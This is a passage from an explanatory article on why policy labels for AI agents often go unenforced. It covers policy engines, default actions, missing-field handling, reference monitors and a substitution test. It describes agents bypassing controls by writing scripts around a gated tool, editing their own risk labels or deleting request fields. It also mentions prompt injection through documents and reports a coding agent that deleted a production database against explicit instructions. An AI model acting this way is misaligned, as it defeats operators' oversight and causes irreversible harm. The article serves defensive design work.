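# AI policy labels that nothing enforces

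## Policy files, labels and cards for AI systems

Organisations that build or run AI systems use structured files to record information such as who operates a system, what data it may read, how dangerous it is and whether a person must oversee it. A label is a named value attached to a system, tool, model or document, such as `risk_class: high` or `read-only`. Some labels change how a program behaves when it reads them, while others only inform people. An unenforced label is worded as a rule or limit, but no program or person makes sure it is followed.

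The a2p protocol, short for Agent 2 Profile, supplies an ordinary example. It is a young open standard for profiles that users share with AI agents, and agents publish profiles too. The sample agent in a2p's *Profile Specification* has a named operator, a contact address, a list of capabilities and a promise to keep data for 24 hours. It also has a block about the EU AI Act, the European law that sorts AI systems by risk. Shortened, the block looks like this:

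```
"aiActCompliance": {
  "riskLevel": "limited",
  "humanOversight": { "required": true }
}
```

Suppose someone at the company edits the file, changing the risk level to "high" and the oversight value to false. The program that hosts the agent might read the new risk level and block the agent from starting without a reviewer, a row might change colour on a compliance officer's dashboard, or the agent might run exactly as before. The effect depends on which other programs and people read the file, so nobody can determine it from the file alone.

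The security rules in the a2p specification (a2p, 2026) require every implementation to check the format of identifiers, authenticate requests, guard against replayed requests and return standard error codes. None of these duties involves the `aiActCompliance` block. Implementations may add their own checks, so a company could well have built one that reads the oversight field, but the profile would look the same whether or not it had.

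### Policy as code

Many organisations keep their policies in documents, on wikis and in people's heads. Open Policy Agent's *What is Policy?* points out that this gives little guarantee that anyone follows the rules, while automated rules are often hard to understand and expensive to maintain. Policy-as-code is meant to address both problems by putting a system's rules in a machine-readable file that software can evaluate, test and version, like source code. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense for rules about who may use shared data and models, and includes computational enforcement in the definition.

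Writing a policy file does not enforce the policy. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source cloud software, splits automated governance into policy, evaluation, enforcement and audit. A team can have a policy without the other three. The policy file can be under version control, with a reviewer's approval and a full set of tests, and still affect nothing until software evaluates it and acts on the result.

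Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose engine for the evaluation step. Other software sends it structured data, such as a user's name and the requested operation, and receives a decision (Open Policy Agent, *Introduction*). OPA policies are written in Rego, which Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* traces to Datalog, a decades-old query language. In machine learning, engineers can use OPA as a gate before deployment. The rules check a model's configuration and monitoring results, and the pipeline blocks an update that misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of this and related technology. Many of the studies proposed architectures or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings, so evidence that the designs work in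 daily use is limited.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed Cedar for the narrower purpose of authorisation, which means deciding who may do what to which resource. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a principal (whoever makes the request) on a resource, and it may add conditions. The language has no loops, so its policies are quick to evaluate and can be analysed mathematically. For instance, if a permit policy applies only to customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", AWS's analysis tool can prove that the policy will never allow anything.

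Other engines read their rules from YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values, instead of using a special language. Microsoft's draft specification *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) works this way. Each rule has a condition and an action. The condition consists of a field, an operator and a value. The action is allow, deny, audit (permit the request and log it) or block (the same as deny). One of Microsoft's examples denies any request in which `tool_name` equals `execute_code`.

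### From tool call to decision

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can act as well as write. A tool is a function that this software offers the model, such as a web search, a database query or a way to send email. The model only produces output. When that output contains a request to use a tool, a surrounding program called the orchestrator runs the tool and returns the result to the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that controls belong between the model and its tools, because the model can affect the outside world only through the orchestrator.

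A prompt-level instruction is a rule that an operator gives a language model as text, such as "never refund more than $500". The model may not follow it. When Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification, a format for agent rules, it described such instructions as useful but unenforceable, because they reach the model in the same stream as users' messages, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's text. AWS likewise says that language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so an attacker can hide a command in a document that the agent reads. Both companies offer policy engines and have an interest in making prompts look weak, but their explanation does not depend on that interest. It shows why a written instruction differs from a check outside the model.

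AWS has such a check in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. It announced the feature's general release on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. In the example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user named John may use a refund tool, with a limit of $500.

Suppose John signs in and asks the agent to refund a customer $300. The model produces a call to the refund tool with 300 as the amount. The call goes to a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that intercepts the traffic passing through it, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes. The policy engine compares the request with the Cedar policies. One permit policy applies, because the username and tool match and the amount is low enough, and no forbid policy does. The engine therefore returns "allow" and the gateway passes the call to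 the tool. If the model had put 700 in the call, the amount would have been over the limit, the engine would have returned "deny", and the refund tool would never have received the request. The policy has to limit the amount because the model supplies it, whereas the username comes from John's sign-in token, which the model cannot alter.

The Cedar code in AWS's example doesn't match the written rule it is meant to enforce. The text allows refunds of $500 or less, but the Cedar condition beneath it requires an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails.

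NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a policy decision point, which evaluates the applicable policies and computes the answer, from a policy enforcement point, which carries out the answer by letting the request through or stopping it. In the refund case, the policy engine is the decision point and the gateway is the enforcement point. Vendors use the terms more loosely. Microsoft's specification calls its engine the "single enforcement point", but in Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* a separate layer of software obtains the decision and halts the agent when the answer is deny. NIST's distinction is more useful because a decision point can't stop a request on its own. Cedar also leaves enforcement to the application, which performs the operation or returns an error, so an application that ignores Cedar's answer will perform the operation even when the answer is deny.

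### When no rule matches

Policy authors cannot foresee every request, so an engine needs a default action for requests that no rule covers. In Cedar the default is deny, so an empty set of policies refuses everything. In Agent OS the default is allow unless an author changes it, and the engine also allows a request when it has loaded no policy file. If evaluation fails with an error, however, Microsoft's specification requires a deny. In Rego, the author chooses the default. Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron laboratory, tells policy authors to make "false" the default for `allow` and to set it to true only where a request meets the criteria.

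The choice of default determines what happens when a developer forgets to write a rule. For example, a developer might give an agent a new tool, `delete_records`, without writing a rule for it. Under Cedar, the first call fails, and the developer soon finds out why. Under Agent OS with its original default, the call succeeds, and nobody may notice the missing rule until someone reads the logs or finds that records are gone.

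Even an explicit default needs checking against the other rules in the file, because they may match first. Microsoft's tutorial includes a sample production policy named "strict", whose default action is deny. The same file has a low-priority rule that matches every request with a non-empty tool name and has the action "audit", which permits the call and logs it. The engine checks rules in priority order and stops at the first match. This file therefore allows a call to `delete_records` that stays within its other limits, because the call matches the audit rule. Among requests within those limits, the default deny applies only to those with no tool name.

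### Cards and descriptive labels

Organisations also describe AI systems in documents meant mainly for people. A model card describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Developers usually publish it alongside the model, often with a few structured fields that a website can index, such as the licence and the language. A system card is a developer's report on the risks it tested for in a released model and the safeguards around that model. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models.

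Many labels in cards and policy files are there to provide information and don't need to enforce anything. A person with a complaint can use the operator's name and address in an a2p profile to contact the operator. The a2p specification recommends that agents publish their profiles at a predictable web address so that others can discover them. In Agent OS, a policy's name is meant to make audit logs readable, and a rule's `message` explains a decision to whoever receives it. Cedar lets authors attach annotations that other services can read but that don't affect how the policy is evaluated. A company with two hundred agents may want the `riskLevel` field only to list the agents in each category, find out who owns them and report the totals to its board. The label must be accurate for this purpose, but no engine has to act on it.

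It can be hard to tell from a label whether anything enforces it. A user's profile in a2p can include `accessPolicies`, with a `deny` list that covers health and financial data. a2p's *Architecture* describes a design in which a gateway passes the profile through a policy engine and gives the agent a filtered copy, so editing the `deny` list changes what the agent receives. The agent's own profile has a line about human oversight in the same JSON format, with the same true-or-false values, but the protocol specifies no function for that line.

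Similar wording across products makes it easier to mistake an unenforced label for a working rule. When Agent OS's `require_human_approval` setting is true, Microsoft's specification requires the standard interceptor to deny the tool call. The a2p field `humanOversight.required` sounds like the same setting, but the a2p specification attaches no such requirement to it. A label can also seem to enforce a restriction that actually comes from a nearby rule. Microsoft's announcement of the Agent Control Specification includes an email agent whose configuration file marks the `send_email` tool as `clearance: internal`. The agent cannot write to outside addresses, but a separate Rego policy blocks those emails by checking the recipient. Someone who read only the configuration file could easily think the clearance label blocked them.

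Project documentation can make it even harder to tell descriptions from enforced rules. A table in a2p's *EU AI Act Compliance* lists transparency duties with their "Implementation", and the entry for marking AI-generated content is "Declared in profile". Under the heading "Built for Compliance", the project's home page lists risk classification and human oversight among the things a2p offers. An operator may have working marking software and a staffed review desk elsewhere, but the profile would contain the same lines if the operator had neither. Because descriptions and rules share one syntax, a reader who has only the file cannot tell them apart.

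## What makes a policy label enforced

A label is enforced in a deployment when its value decides whether the actions it covers go ahead. Suppose a company registers an AI agent with the label `risk_class: high`, and its rule for high-risk agents is that a person must approve every message before it leaves the company. The company enforces the label if five conditions hold:

1. A program or person reads the label.
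2. That reader has the other facts the rule depends on when the decision is due.
3. The decision depends on the label's value.
4. An enforcement point carries out the decision, and actions cannot go around it.
5. If any of these parts fails, the action stops.

To enforce a policy label, a program must do more than read it. Some programs, for example, only display the read-only hints that tools carry under MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools.

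In the example, the policy engine also needs information on whether a message is going outside the company and whether anyone has approved it. If approvals are recorded in an email thread that the engine can't search, it can't apply the rule. Some facts are hard to establish. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the recipient against the list exactly, but deciding whether the text contains personal information requires a judgement that will sometimes be wrong. Ray therefore takes the answers to such questions as given when proving what a gate can enforce.

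Facts also go out of date. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US agencies CISA and NSA, along with allied cybersecurity agencies, recommend evaluating policy at each invocation instead of once at startup. An engine that reads `risk_class` only when the agent starts will miss a change made an hour later.

For a policy label to be enforced, a decision has to depend on its value, as two example policies in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) show. The paper is mostly conceptual and has authors at Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine. One policy rejects any agent whose record lacks a purpose, an owner or a risk classification. It checks only that the fields are filled in, so changing the risk classification from "high" to "low" does not affect its decision. The other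 policy blocks external actions by high-risk agents until the record of the run contains a human approval, so the same change would let the agent send an external message without approval.

The engine's decisions affect only the actions that reach it. An agent that can run code might write a short script that sends email directly, instead of using the email tool that the company controls. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent chooses whether to call the engine, and enforced if the system prevents any action from running without passing through the engine. In Kyvvu's product, agents call the engine before each step. This counts as enforced only if the software around the agent makes the call every time and the agent cannot skip it.

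The last condition covers crashes, timeouts and missing data. AgenticRei, Joshi and colleagues' prototype, returns "deny" if the evaluation raises an error, times out or finds no rule, but an engine outage then stops every agent that depends on the engine. A company could reasonably let its low-risk agents continue during an outage, but any limits on those agents would then hold only while the engine was running.

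### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers studied bypassed checks long before AI agents existed. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who could write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the main threat as a malicious user with legitimate access who writes a program to reach data they have no right to see. Computers at the time checked which parts of memory a user's program could access, but they usually suspended the check for the operating system, so a user who gained control of part of the operating system could read everything.

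Anderson's solution was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks whether the program's user is authorised to do so. Anderson required the mechanism that implements the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test.

For an AI agent, both the label and the engine must be tamper-proof. If the agent can edit its own registration record, it can change `risk_class` to "low", and the engine will let it send its message. Anderson's "always invoked" requirement was demanding in 1972 because he applied it to the operating system itself. For an agent, the equivalent requirement covers the scripts it writes and the other agents it delegates work to, as well as the tools on its official list.

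The size requirement concerns the evidence that a label is enforced, and the five conditions can hold without it. A large monitor could work perfectly, but nobody would be able to show that it did. Anderson noted that operating systems had grown to more than 100,000 instructions and judged it virtually impossible to validate their design.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's idea to agents that run terminal commands. A command's effects are hard to predict from its text, because one line can start a program that reads files and contacts websites. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds its network requests at a proxy and records its calls to the operating system. From those calls it infers simple actions such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the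 requests. Otherwise it discards both.

The researchers wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They proved, among other things, that a policy marked as required cannot be bypassed within the policy system and that a denied action leaves the recorded labels unchanged. Enforcement also depends on components the proofs don't cover, including the operating system's kernel, the proxy and the component that infers what a command did. If that last component missed an upload, the system would not check the upload against the policy.

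### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and halt it when it is about to violate a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. These mechanisms can observe only the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, not what it will do later or might have done instead, so there are some policies they cannot enforce, however well they are built.

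Schneider's result follows from that limitation. The monitor has to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. Write OK(x) if a run x is acceptable. Any policy the monitor enforces must then satisfy two further conditions:

```
If OK(t) is false, then OK(t followed by u) is false for every u.
If OK(x) is false, then OK(first i steps of x) is false for some finite i.
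```

The first line holds because the program might end immediately after t. The monitor can't let an unacceptable run continue just because later steps might make it acceptable, so it must reject the run and every continuation of it. The second line holds because a monitor that rejects a run must do so after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all these requirements are called safety properties, a technical term for rules that some identifiable bad thing never happens.

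"Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. If it has, the next attempt to send a message breaks the rule. Schneider shows that no such monitor can guarantee that a customer who pays will receive the service. The service might still arrive at any moment after the payment, so the run never definitely breaks the rule. Ray proves the same limit for AI agents, using the rule that every "pay" is eventually followed by a "confirm". A gate that has to allow or refuse a payment on the spot cannot wait to see whether the confirmation comes. It could refuse all payments, but that would also block the ones that would have been confirmed.

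The wording of a label can determine whether a gate can enforce it. A gate can enforce "No decision letter goes out before a recorded review", which is a safety property, by holding back the letter. It can't enforce "A person will review every decision", which is a promise about the future, because it can't make the review happen.

Adding a deadline to a promise doesn't necessarily make it enforceable. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since the rule is broken at the moment the time runs out, but a monitor still can't enforce it because it can't stop the clock. The sample a2p agent's promise to keep data for 24 hours has the same problem if it means that the data will be gone after a day. Refusing actions won't delete anything, so the operator needs a program that deletes the data.

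Mechanisms that can do more than refuse actions can enforce more rules. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that delays an agent's actions, which gives it time to determine whether they were authorised. AgenticRei handles duties that follow an action, such as notifying the head of security after installing software. It permits the installation, adds the text of the duty to the result returned to the agent, and starts a timer. If the agent has not sent the notification by the deadline, the system alerts someone. This catches a missed notification, but only after the software is installed, and the system still relies on the agent to carry out the duty. A stricter design would have the surrounding software send the notification itself.

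### The substitution test

One way to find out whether a label affects anything is to change its value while keeping everything else the same. Let r be a request, such as a particular email to a particular address. Let v be the label's value, and let s stand for the rest of the system, including its other labels and whether its other controls are working. Write D(v, r, s) for what happens to the request: it goes through, waits or stops. The label passes the substitution test if

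```
D(v1, r, s) ≠ D(v2, r, s)
```

for at least one pair of values v1 and v2, one request r and one state s.

An example in the Tether paper comes close to this test. An agent uploads a harmless report to a website, and Tether allows it because the file has the label "Public". The agent then copies a sensitive list of company servers over the report. Tether changes the file's label to "Sensitive" and blocks the agent when it runs the same upload command again. The comparison isn't perfect, because the copy changed the file's contents as well as its label. But the rule that Sistla and colleagues give for this example depends only on the label, so marking the original report "Sensitive" would have blocked the first upload too.

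The tester has to choose a request that the label should affect. If a tool is labeled `read-only`, a request to read a file should succeed with or without the label, so only an attempt to write can reveal whether the label makes a difference.

Logs of normal operation cannot replace the substitution test. An agent labelled `read-only` may have gone six months without changing a file because a gate stopped it, or because it never tried. Schneider makes a related point about information flow, that a single run can't show whether one variable affects another because the answer depends on what would have happened in other possible runs. Researchers at SRI, a research institute, developed a theory of such questions called noninterference. One part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence the outputs the second receives. A label that fails the substitution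 test for every request is noninterfering with the system's actions in much the same way.

An unenforced label can also pass the test that every enforced label must pass. If a tester counts any change in the system, a label passes by altering a log entry or the colour of a row on a dashboard. The definition of D excludes those changes by counting only what happens to the request. But a label can affect the request in a way that has nothing to do with the rule. For example, a company might send requests from agents with `risk_class: high` through a slower server to save money. Changing the label would then change how long a request waits, but no person would approve it in either case.

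A label can also have the right effect on the usual route but no effect on others. Suppose the email tool refuses unapproved messages from agents labeled high-risk and allows them from agents labeled low-risk. A script might still be able to send the same message, or the message might go out while the policy engine is down. An audit has to test those cases separately.

### Similar problems with different causes

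A false label can be fully enforced. If an employee marks a file of customer records "Public", a gate that enforces the label will allow an agent to upload it. The gate is working correctly, so the fix is to correct the label. Tether reduces one source of false labels by applying a file's sensitivity to its copies. As a precaution, when a script reads a sensitive file and then writes to another, Tether treats the second file as sensitive even if the script copied none of the data, which can block harmless work.

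Enforcement can also be poor even when the label is accurate. For example, the AWS refund policy rejected a refund of exactly $500. Similarly, a gate that looks for personal information may miss some of it. Ray shows that, for a given amount of information about each request, a gate can reduce its misses only so far without blocking more legitimate requests. Unlike a company with an unenforced label, a company with this problem already has a check to correct, either by improving the detector or by fixing the condition.

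On two sets of recorded coding-agent runs, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. That scope excluded attacks through parts of the system that Tether didn't trace, such as a database, and attacks that broke no rule about data flow. The results are good evidence that Tether enforces sensitivity labels on files, but an operator can learn little from them about whether it would enforce a rule on the contents of a database.

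In audit-only mode, an engine reads the label, evaluates the rule and records any violation but lets the action through, so the rule is not enforced. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting new policies this way, because a rule that looks sensible by itself may block a lot of useful work when applied to real traffic. The company is still better off than if no program read the label, because it will have a list of violations and can start blocking them by changing a setting. Sometimes recording is the only option, for example when another company runs the agent and supplies logs but offers no way to intercept its actions.

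People and courts may also enforce a rule after someone has broken it. A licence might limit a model to research use even though no technical barrier stops companies from downloading it for commercial use. If a company sells a product built on the model, the owner can sue. A lawyer would call the research-only restriction enforceable, and the prospect of a lawsuit may influence what companies do. But a court, unlike a technical barrier, acts only after someone has discovered the violation and has the money and legal standing to sue.

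### Borderline cases

Under the definition, a label can be enforced even if only a person reads it. Suppose a reviewer approves outgoing messages on a screen that displays `contains_health_data: true`, and no program uses the field. For the label to be enforced, each message has to wait for the reviewer, the reviewer has to refuse it when the label calls for refusal, and a missing answer has to count as a refusal. If messages go out automatically after an hour without a response, the label isn't enforced, because a message can be sent without review.

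It is harder to establish whether the reviewer's decision depends on the label. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a person who faces a long record under time pressure may approve it without scrutiny. The engine can confirm that someone pressed "approve", but not that they looked at the label. The substitution test works here too. A tester can submit the same message with different labels and compare the reviewer's decisions. A reviewer who approves everything enforces only the requirement to obtain an approval.

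When only the model reads a policy label, the operator is writing a rule in the prompt and hoping the model will follow it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Baracaldo's main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly told not to change anything. Access control outside the model could have blocked the deletion regardless of what the agent had concluded.

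A label in a prompt may well change which requests the model makes, but it doesn't change what happens to a request after that. The label therefore fails the substitution test when the tester keeps the request fixed.

An unenforced label may be more effective than an enforced one, because a well-trained model might break a rule less often than a badly written gate would let it be broken. But the model's compliance is a tendency that has to be measured, and it may change when the operator switches to a new model or an attacker finds the right words. For rules that a program can check, there is also some evidence that operators need not choose between safety and usefulness. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small Python checks that compared an agent's tool calls with the contents of a database, and found that they prevented unsafe actions and raised the share of tasks completed correctly.

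Not every rule allows such a check. Baracaldo gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for which no exact test exists. An operator can use a second model as a judge and build the gate to follow its verdict. The first model can't ignore that verdict, so the rule is enforced, although with errors. Kaptein and colleagues want the policy itself to be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce its decisions, but their framework allows such a judge by treating the call to it as one more step in the recorded run.

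A warning can deter people without being enforced. A banner that reads "All sessions are monitored" may stop some employees from copying customer data, even if nobody monitors anything. Like a prompt, it works by changing which requests people make, but nothing stops an employee who ignores it. It may also lose its effect once employees learn that nobody is watching.

A policy label can accurately describe a control that would exist without it. For example, an agent might have the label `network: none` and run on a machine with no network connection. Changing the label would not connect the agent. If an engineer later connects the machine for a new project, the label may still read `none`. An organisation can reduce that risk by generating the label from the machine's actual settings, which keeps the label current but does not make it a control.

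A backup control can hide the effect of an enforced label. Suppose a policy engine reads `network: none` and refuses all network requests, while a firewall also blocks them. Changing the label has no visible effect while the firewall is working. With the firewall switched off in a test environment, the same change determines whether a request gets out, so the label passes the substitution test. This is why s has to include states in which other controls have failed.

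## How policy engines come to ignore a label

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software for controlling what AI agents do. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists seven packages, including Agent OS, and says that the Agent OS policy engine intercepts every action before the agent carries it out. An engine can check every action and still ignore a label. Microsoft has published a draft specification of the engine, along with design records and a list of known limitations, so anyone can follow a request through the engine and see where a label stops having any effect. All five versions of the engine, including those in Python and Go, must follow the specification, although a particular release might depart from it.

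### Labels that no rule reads

Many policy formats have a place for notes that the engine does not evaluate, such as Cedar's annotations:

```
@requires_review("true")
permit(principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource);
```

Cedar permits the email whether the annotation is "true" or "false". An application could still enforce the annotation, because Cedar reports which policies produced a decision, but a developer would have to write the code that looks up those policies' annotations and holds the email for a reviewer.

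Rego has comment blocks that begin with `# METADATA` and contain a title, a description, the authors and a `custom` section for anything else. A line such as `risk_class: high` in the `custom` section does not affect the rule beneath it unless the policy reads the value with one of Rego's metadata functions or another program extracts it.

The Agent Control Specification (ACS), which Microsoft is adopting as the policy layer for version 5.0 of its toolkit, has similar fields. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes a free-form `metadata` block, tool entries that accept arbitrary fields, and a "descriptive label" called `policy_target_kind`. A policy may read some of these values but doesn't have to. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a tutorial, shows the full policy for the email tool marked `clearance: internal`. The policy receives the clearance as part of its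 input, but none of its conditions reads it, so changing "internal" to "public" would have no effect. The policy is also a poor match for the label, because it allows every address except those ending in `@example.net`.

Other fields need a program outside the rule engine to enforce them. An Agent OS policy can include limits on memory, processor use, running time and network access for a sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running an agent's code. Microsoft's specification requires the rule engine to ignore these limits and leaves them to the sandbox software. This is sensible because a rule engine can't cap a program's memory. But if an operator copies the file to a deployment with no sandbox, it will still contain the line `max_memory_mb: 512`, and nothing will enforce that limit.

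Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines, has a well-known case of the same problem. A NetworkPolicy is a Kubernetes object that restricts network traffic to and from a group of containers. Kubernetes stores the object whether or not the cluster has the separate network plugin needed to enforce it. Without such a plugin, the policy has no effect, according to the Kubernetes documentation. An administrator who lists the policies on two clusters may therefore see identical entries when only one cluster blocks any traffic.

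A spelling mistake can also disable a safeguard. Microsoft's specification requires Agent OS to ignore unknown fields silently when it loads a policy object, so that an older engine can open files written for a newer one. Suppose an author writes `require_human_aproval: true`. The engine skips the misspelled line and leaves `require_human_approval` at its default of false, so tool calls go ahead without approval. The engine would also skip a correctly spelled safeguard that Microsoft added after the operator installed the engine. Some formats avoid this by letting authors mark a field so that software that doesn't understand it must reject the file. OpenClaw, an AI agent program, is strict about all fields, and the checker in its *Policy* reports an unsupported section or rule key as invalid.

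Sometimes a field loses its function. RunAgents, an agent platform, has deprecated its `requireApproval` tool setting for runtime authorisation in favour of separate policy rules. It also keeps an access-control mode for the user interface and default settings, but the policy rules decide what an agent may do. A file written before the change could still contain `requireApproval: true` without any policy rule that requires approval.

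A reader can misunderstand even a field that the engine uses. In Agent OS, `allowed_tools: []` permits every tool, although the empty list looks like a ban on all of them. The neighbouring setting `max_tool_calls: 0` does ban them. Microsoft kept both meanings in the software that translates older policies into ACS, so readers can make the same mistake in the new format.

### When the request lacks the field

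Suppose an operator wants to stop high-risk agents from acting and writes this Agent OS policy:

```
rules:
  - name: block-high-risk
    condition:
      field: risk_class
      operator: eq
      value: high
    action: deny
    priority: 100
defaults:
  action: allow
```

The agent's registration record contains `risk_class: high`. However, the host, meaning the program that runs the agent, builds each request from the tool call alone and never copies the label into it:

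```
tool_name: send_email
agent_id: agent-7
```

The engine handles the request as follows:

1. It sorts the rules by priority and starts with `block-high-risk`, the only rule.
2. It looks for `risk_class` in the request and finds nothing. The specification makes any condition on a missing field false, so the rule does not match.
3. With no rules left and no other policy engine connected, it turns to the default action.
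4. The default is allow, so the email goes out.

Deleting the `defaults` block would not change the result, because allow is also the built-in default.

The operator might instead try requiring approval, with a rule that denies the action if `human_approved ne true`, where `ne` means "does not equal". The specification's rule about missing fields covers every operator, so when the field is absent, `human_approved eq true` and `human_approved ne true` are both false, and the deny rule does not fire. It fires only if the host supplies a value other than true, such as false. Many systems record an approval when it happens and otherwise record nothing, and on those systems this rule would never block anything.

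Both rules work better as permissions. The operator sets the default action to deny, then writes a policy that allows the action if `risk_class eq low`, or one that allows it if `human_approved eq true`. If the request lacks the field, the condition is still false and no rule matches, but now the default stops the email.

| What the request contains | Deny rule, default allow | Allow rule, default deny |
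|---|---|---|
| `risk_class: high` | denied | denied |
| `risk_class: low` | allowed | allowed |
| no `risk_class` | **allowed** | denied |
| `human_approved: true` | allowed | allowed |
| `human_approved: false` | denied | denied |
| no `human_approved` | **allowed** | denied |

The rewrite also changes how the policy treats values its author did not think of. An agent labelled `medium` gets through the deny rule but not the allow rule. The operator will have to label every legitimate agent before it can work, which takes effort but also reveals missing labels.

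If the operator puts both allow rules in one file, a request needs to satisfy only one of them. That suits an operator who wants low-risk agents to run freely and all others to get approval. An operator who wants to require both a low risk class and an approval can't safely use rules that each check only one of these fields. Whichever rule allows the fully labelled request will still allow it if the other field is removed. No earlier rule will start to match and block the request, because deleting a field never makes a condition true. Microsoft's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* acknowledges that the YAML format can't join conditions across fields and suggests writing such rules in Rego or Cedar.

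Microsoft's own sample policies check fields that its requests don't contain. Microsoft's *Policy Engine* describes middleware, a layer of software between the agent and its caller, that builds each request from five fields: the agent, the message, a timestamp, a streaming setting and a message count. The sample development policy limits `token_count` and `tool_call_count`, which are not among the five. Neither limit could stop a request built this way, and the policy allows requests by default. The sample production policy also reads only missing fields, but it denies requests by default, so it would refuse every one. An operator would notice that within minutes, but the ineffective development limits could go unnoticed for months. A separate layer in the same design does check tool calls against lists of allowed and denied tools.

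Unit tests can miss this kind of mismatch because the tester usually writes the request by hand. *Governance with the Agent Governance Toolkit* (Dhanave, 2026) describes an agent project with such tests. One passes the engine the tool name `shell_exec` and confirms that a rule blocks it. The test is quick and useful, but because it supplies the tool name, it would pass even if the running agent's requests never contained one.

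Authors can make similar mistakes in other policy languages. In Rego, comparing a missing value with anything gives an undefined result, so a deny rule that depends on the comparison does not fire. Authors can instead write `not input.human_approved`, which is true when the field is absent, so the deny rule fires. In an allow rule, the same operator has the opposite effect. Microsoft's tutorial lists `allow { not input.is_blocked }` among the patterns its toolkit supports, and this rule allows any request without an `is_blocked` field.

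Cedar treats reading a missing attribute as an error and skips the policy that caused it. This is safe for a permit policy, because Cedar denies by default, but dangerous for a forbid policy if another policy permits the action. One of Microsoft's sample Cedar files ends with a policy that permits anything not forbidden. Cedar's validator can catch the mistake in advance if the author supplies a schema that marks the attribute as optional.

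Engine designers can choose safer behaviour. CapFence, a library that checks agents' actions, blocks an action if a policy rule refers to an unknown condition field. According to AI Agent Assembly's *Policy YAML Reference*, the engine checks approval conditions for unknown variables when it loads the policy, and requires approval if it later can't evaluate a condition.

### Failing closed on errors

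Microsoft designed Agent OS to fail closed, which means its policy engine denies an action after any unhandled exception. No setting turns this off. Microsoft's *Fail closed on policy evaluation errors* (2026) explains that an attacker who could trigger errors might otherwise bypass every rule. It adds that people notice and fix mistaken denials, while errors that let actions through are silent.

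This protection does not help in the `risk_class` example, because the specification forbids the engine from treating a missing field as an error. The engine evaluated the condition as false and continued, which led to the kind of silent permission that Microsoft wanted to prevent. An attacker who can delete the field from a request can get the same result without causing an error. Microsoft warns in its specification that a compromised agent could tamper with its own request data if it runs in the same process as the host.

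A field with the wrong type may not cause a denial either. If a rule compares text with a number, the specification leaves the result to each implementation, as long as it raises no unhandled exception. Suppose a host sends a risk score as the text "9" and a rule denies scores greater than 5. The rule might fire in one implementation and not in another.

Each audit log entry has a copy of the request and the name of the matching rule, or null if no rule matched. An operator can search for allowed actions with no matching rule and see which requests lacked a `risk_class`.

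The specification is less clear about what Agent OS does when another policy engine fails. If none of its own rules match, Agent OS can consult OPA or Cedar, which Microsoft calls external backends. Section 14.3 requires Agent OS to skip a backend that returns an error and try the next one. If every backend returns an error, Agent OS applies the default action, which may be allow. But Section 16.1 requires a deny after any evaluation error, including an error in communicating with an external backend.

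The two sections can both be true if read literally. Section 16.1 begins with unhandled exceptions, which interrupt the program, while section 14.3 covers backends that return normally with an error message. But according to Microsoft's backend tutorial, its software catches timeouts and unreachable servers and returns them as error messages. So if a company's only backend is an OPA server and that server goes down, section 14.3 applies and the request falls through to the default action.

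That result conflicts with the purpose of the fail-closed decision, which explicitly covers errors such as backend timeouts. Microsoft's *Pluggable external policy backends via protocol interface* (2026), which has the same date as the draft specification, follows section 14.3 instead, so the first result without an error decides the request and the default action comes last. Until Microsoft resolves the difference, an operator can get the same answer under both sections by setting the default to deny.

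Any runtime failure in ACS returns deny, including a failure to run the policy. In Microsoft's ACS tutorial, readers point the configuration at a missing location for the tool's name and confirm that ACS refuses the call. This protection covers locations that the configuration file names, but not every field that a Rego rule might read. The tutorial's email policy defaults to allow and reads the recipient from a field called `to`. If another email tool stored the address in `recipient`, the rule against external addresses would be undefined and the email would go out. Microsoft still describes ACS as a public preview, so the details may change.

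### Rules that the engine never reaches

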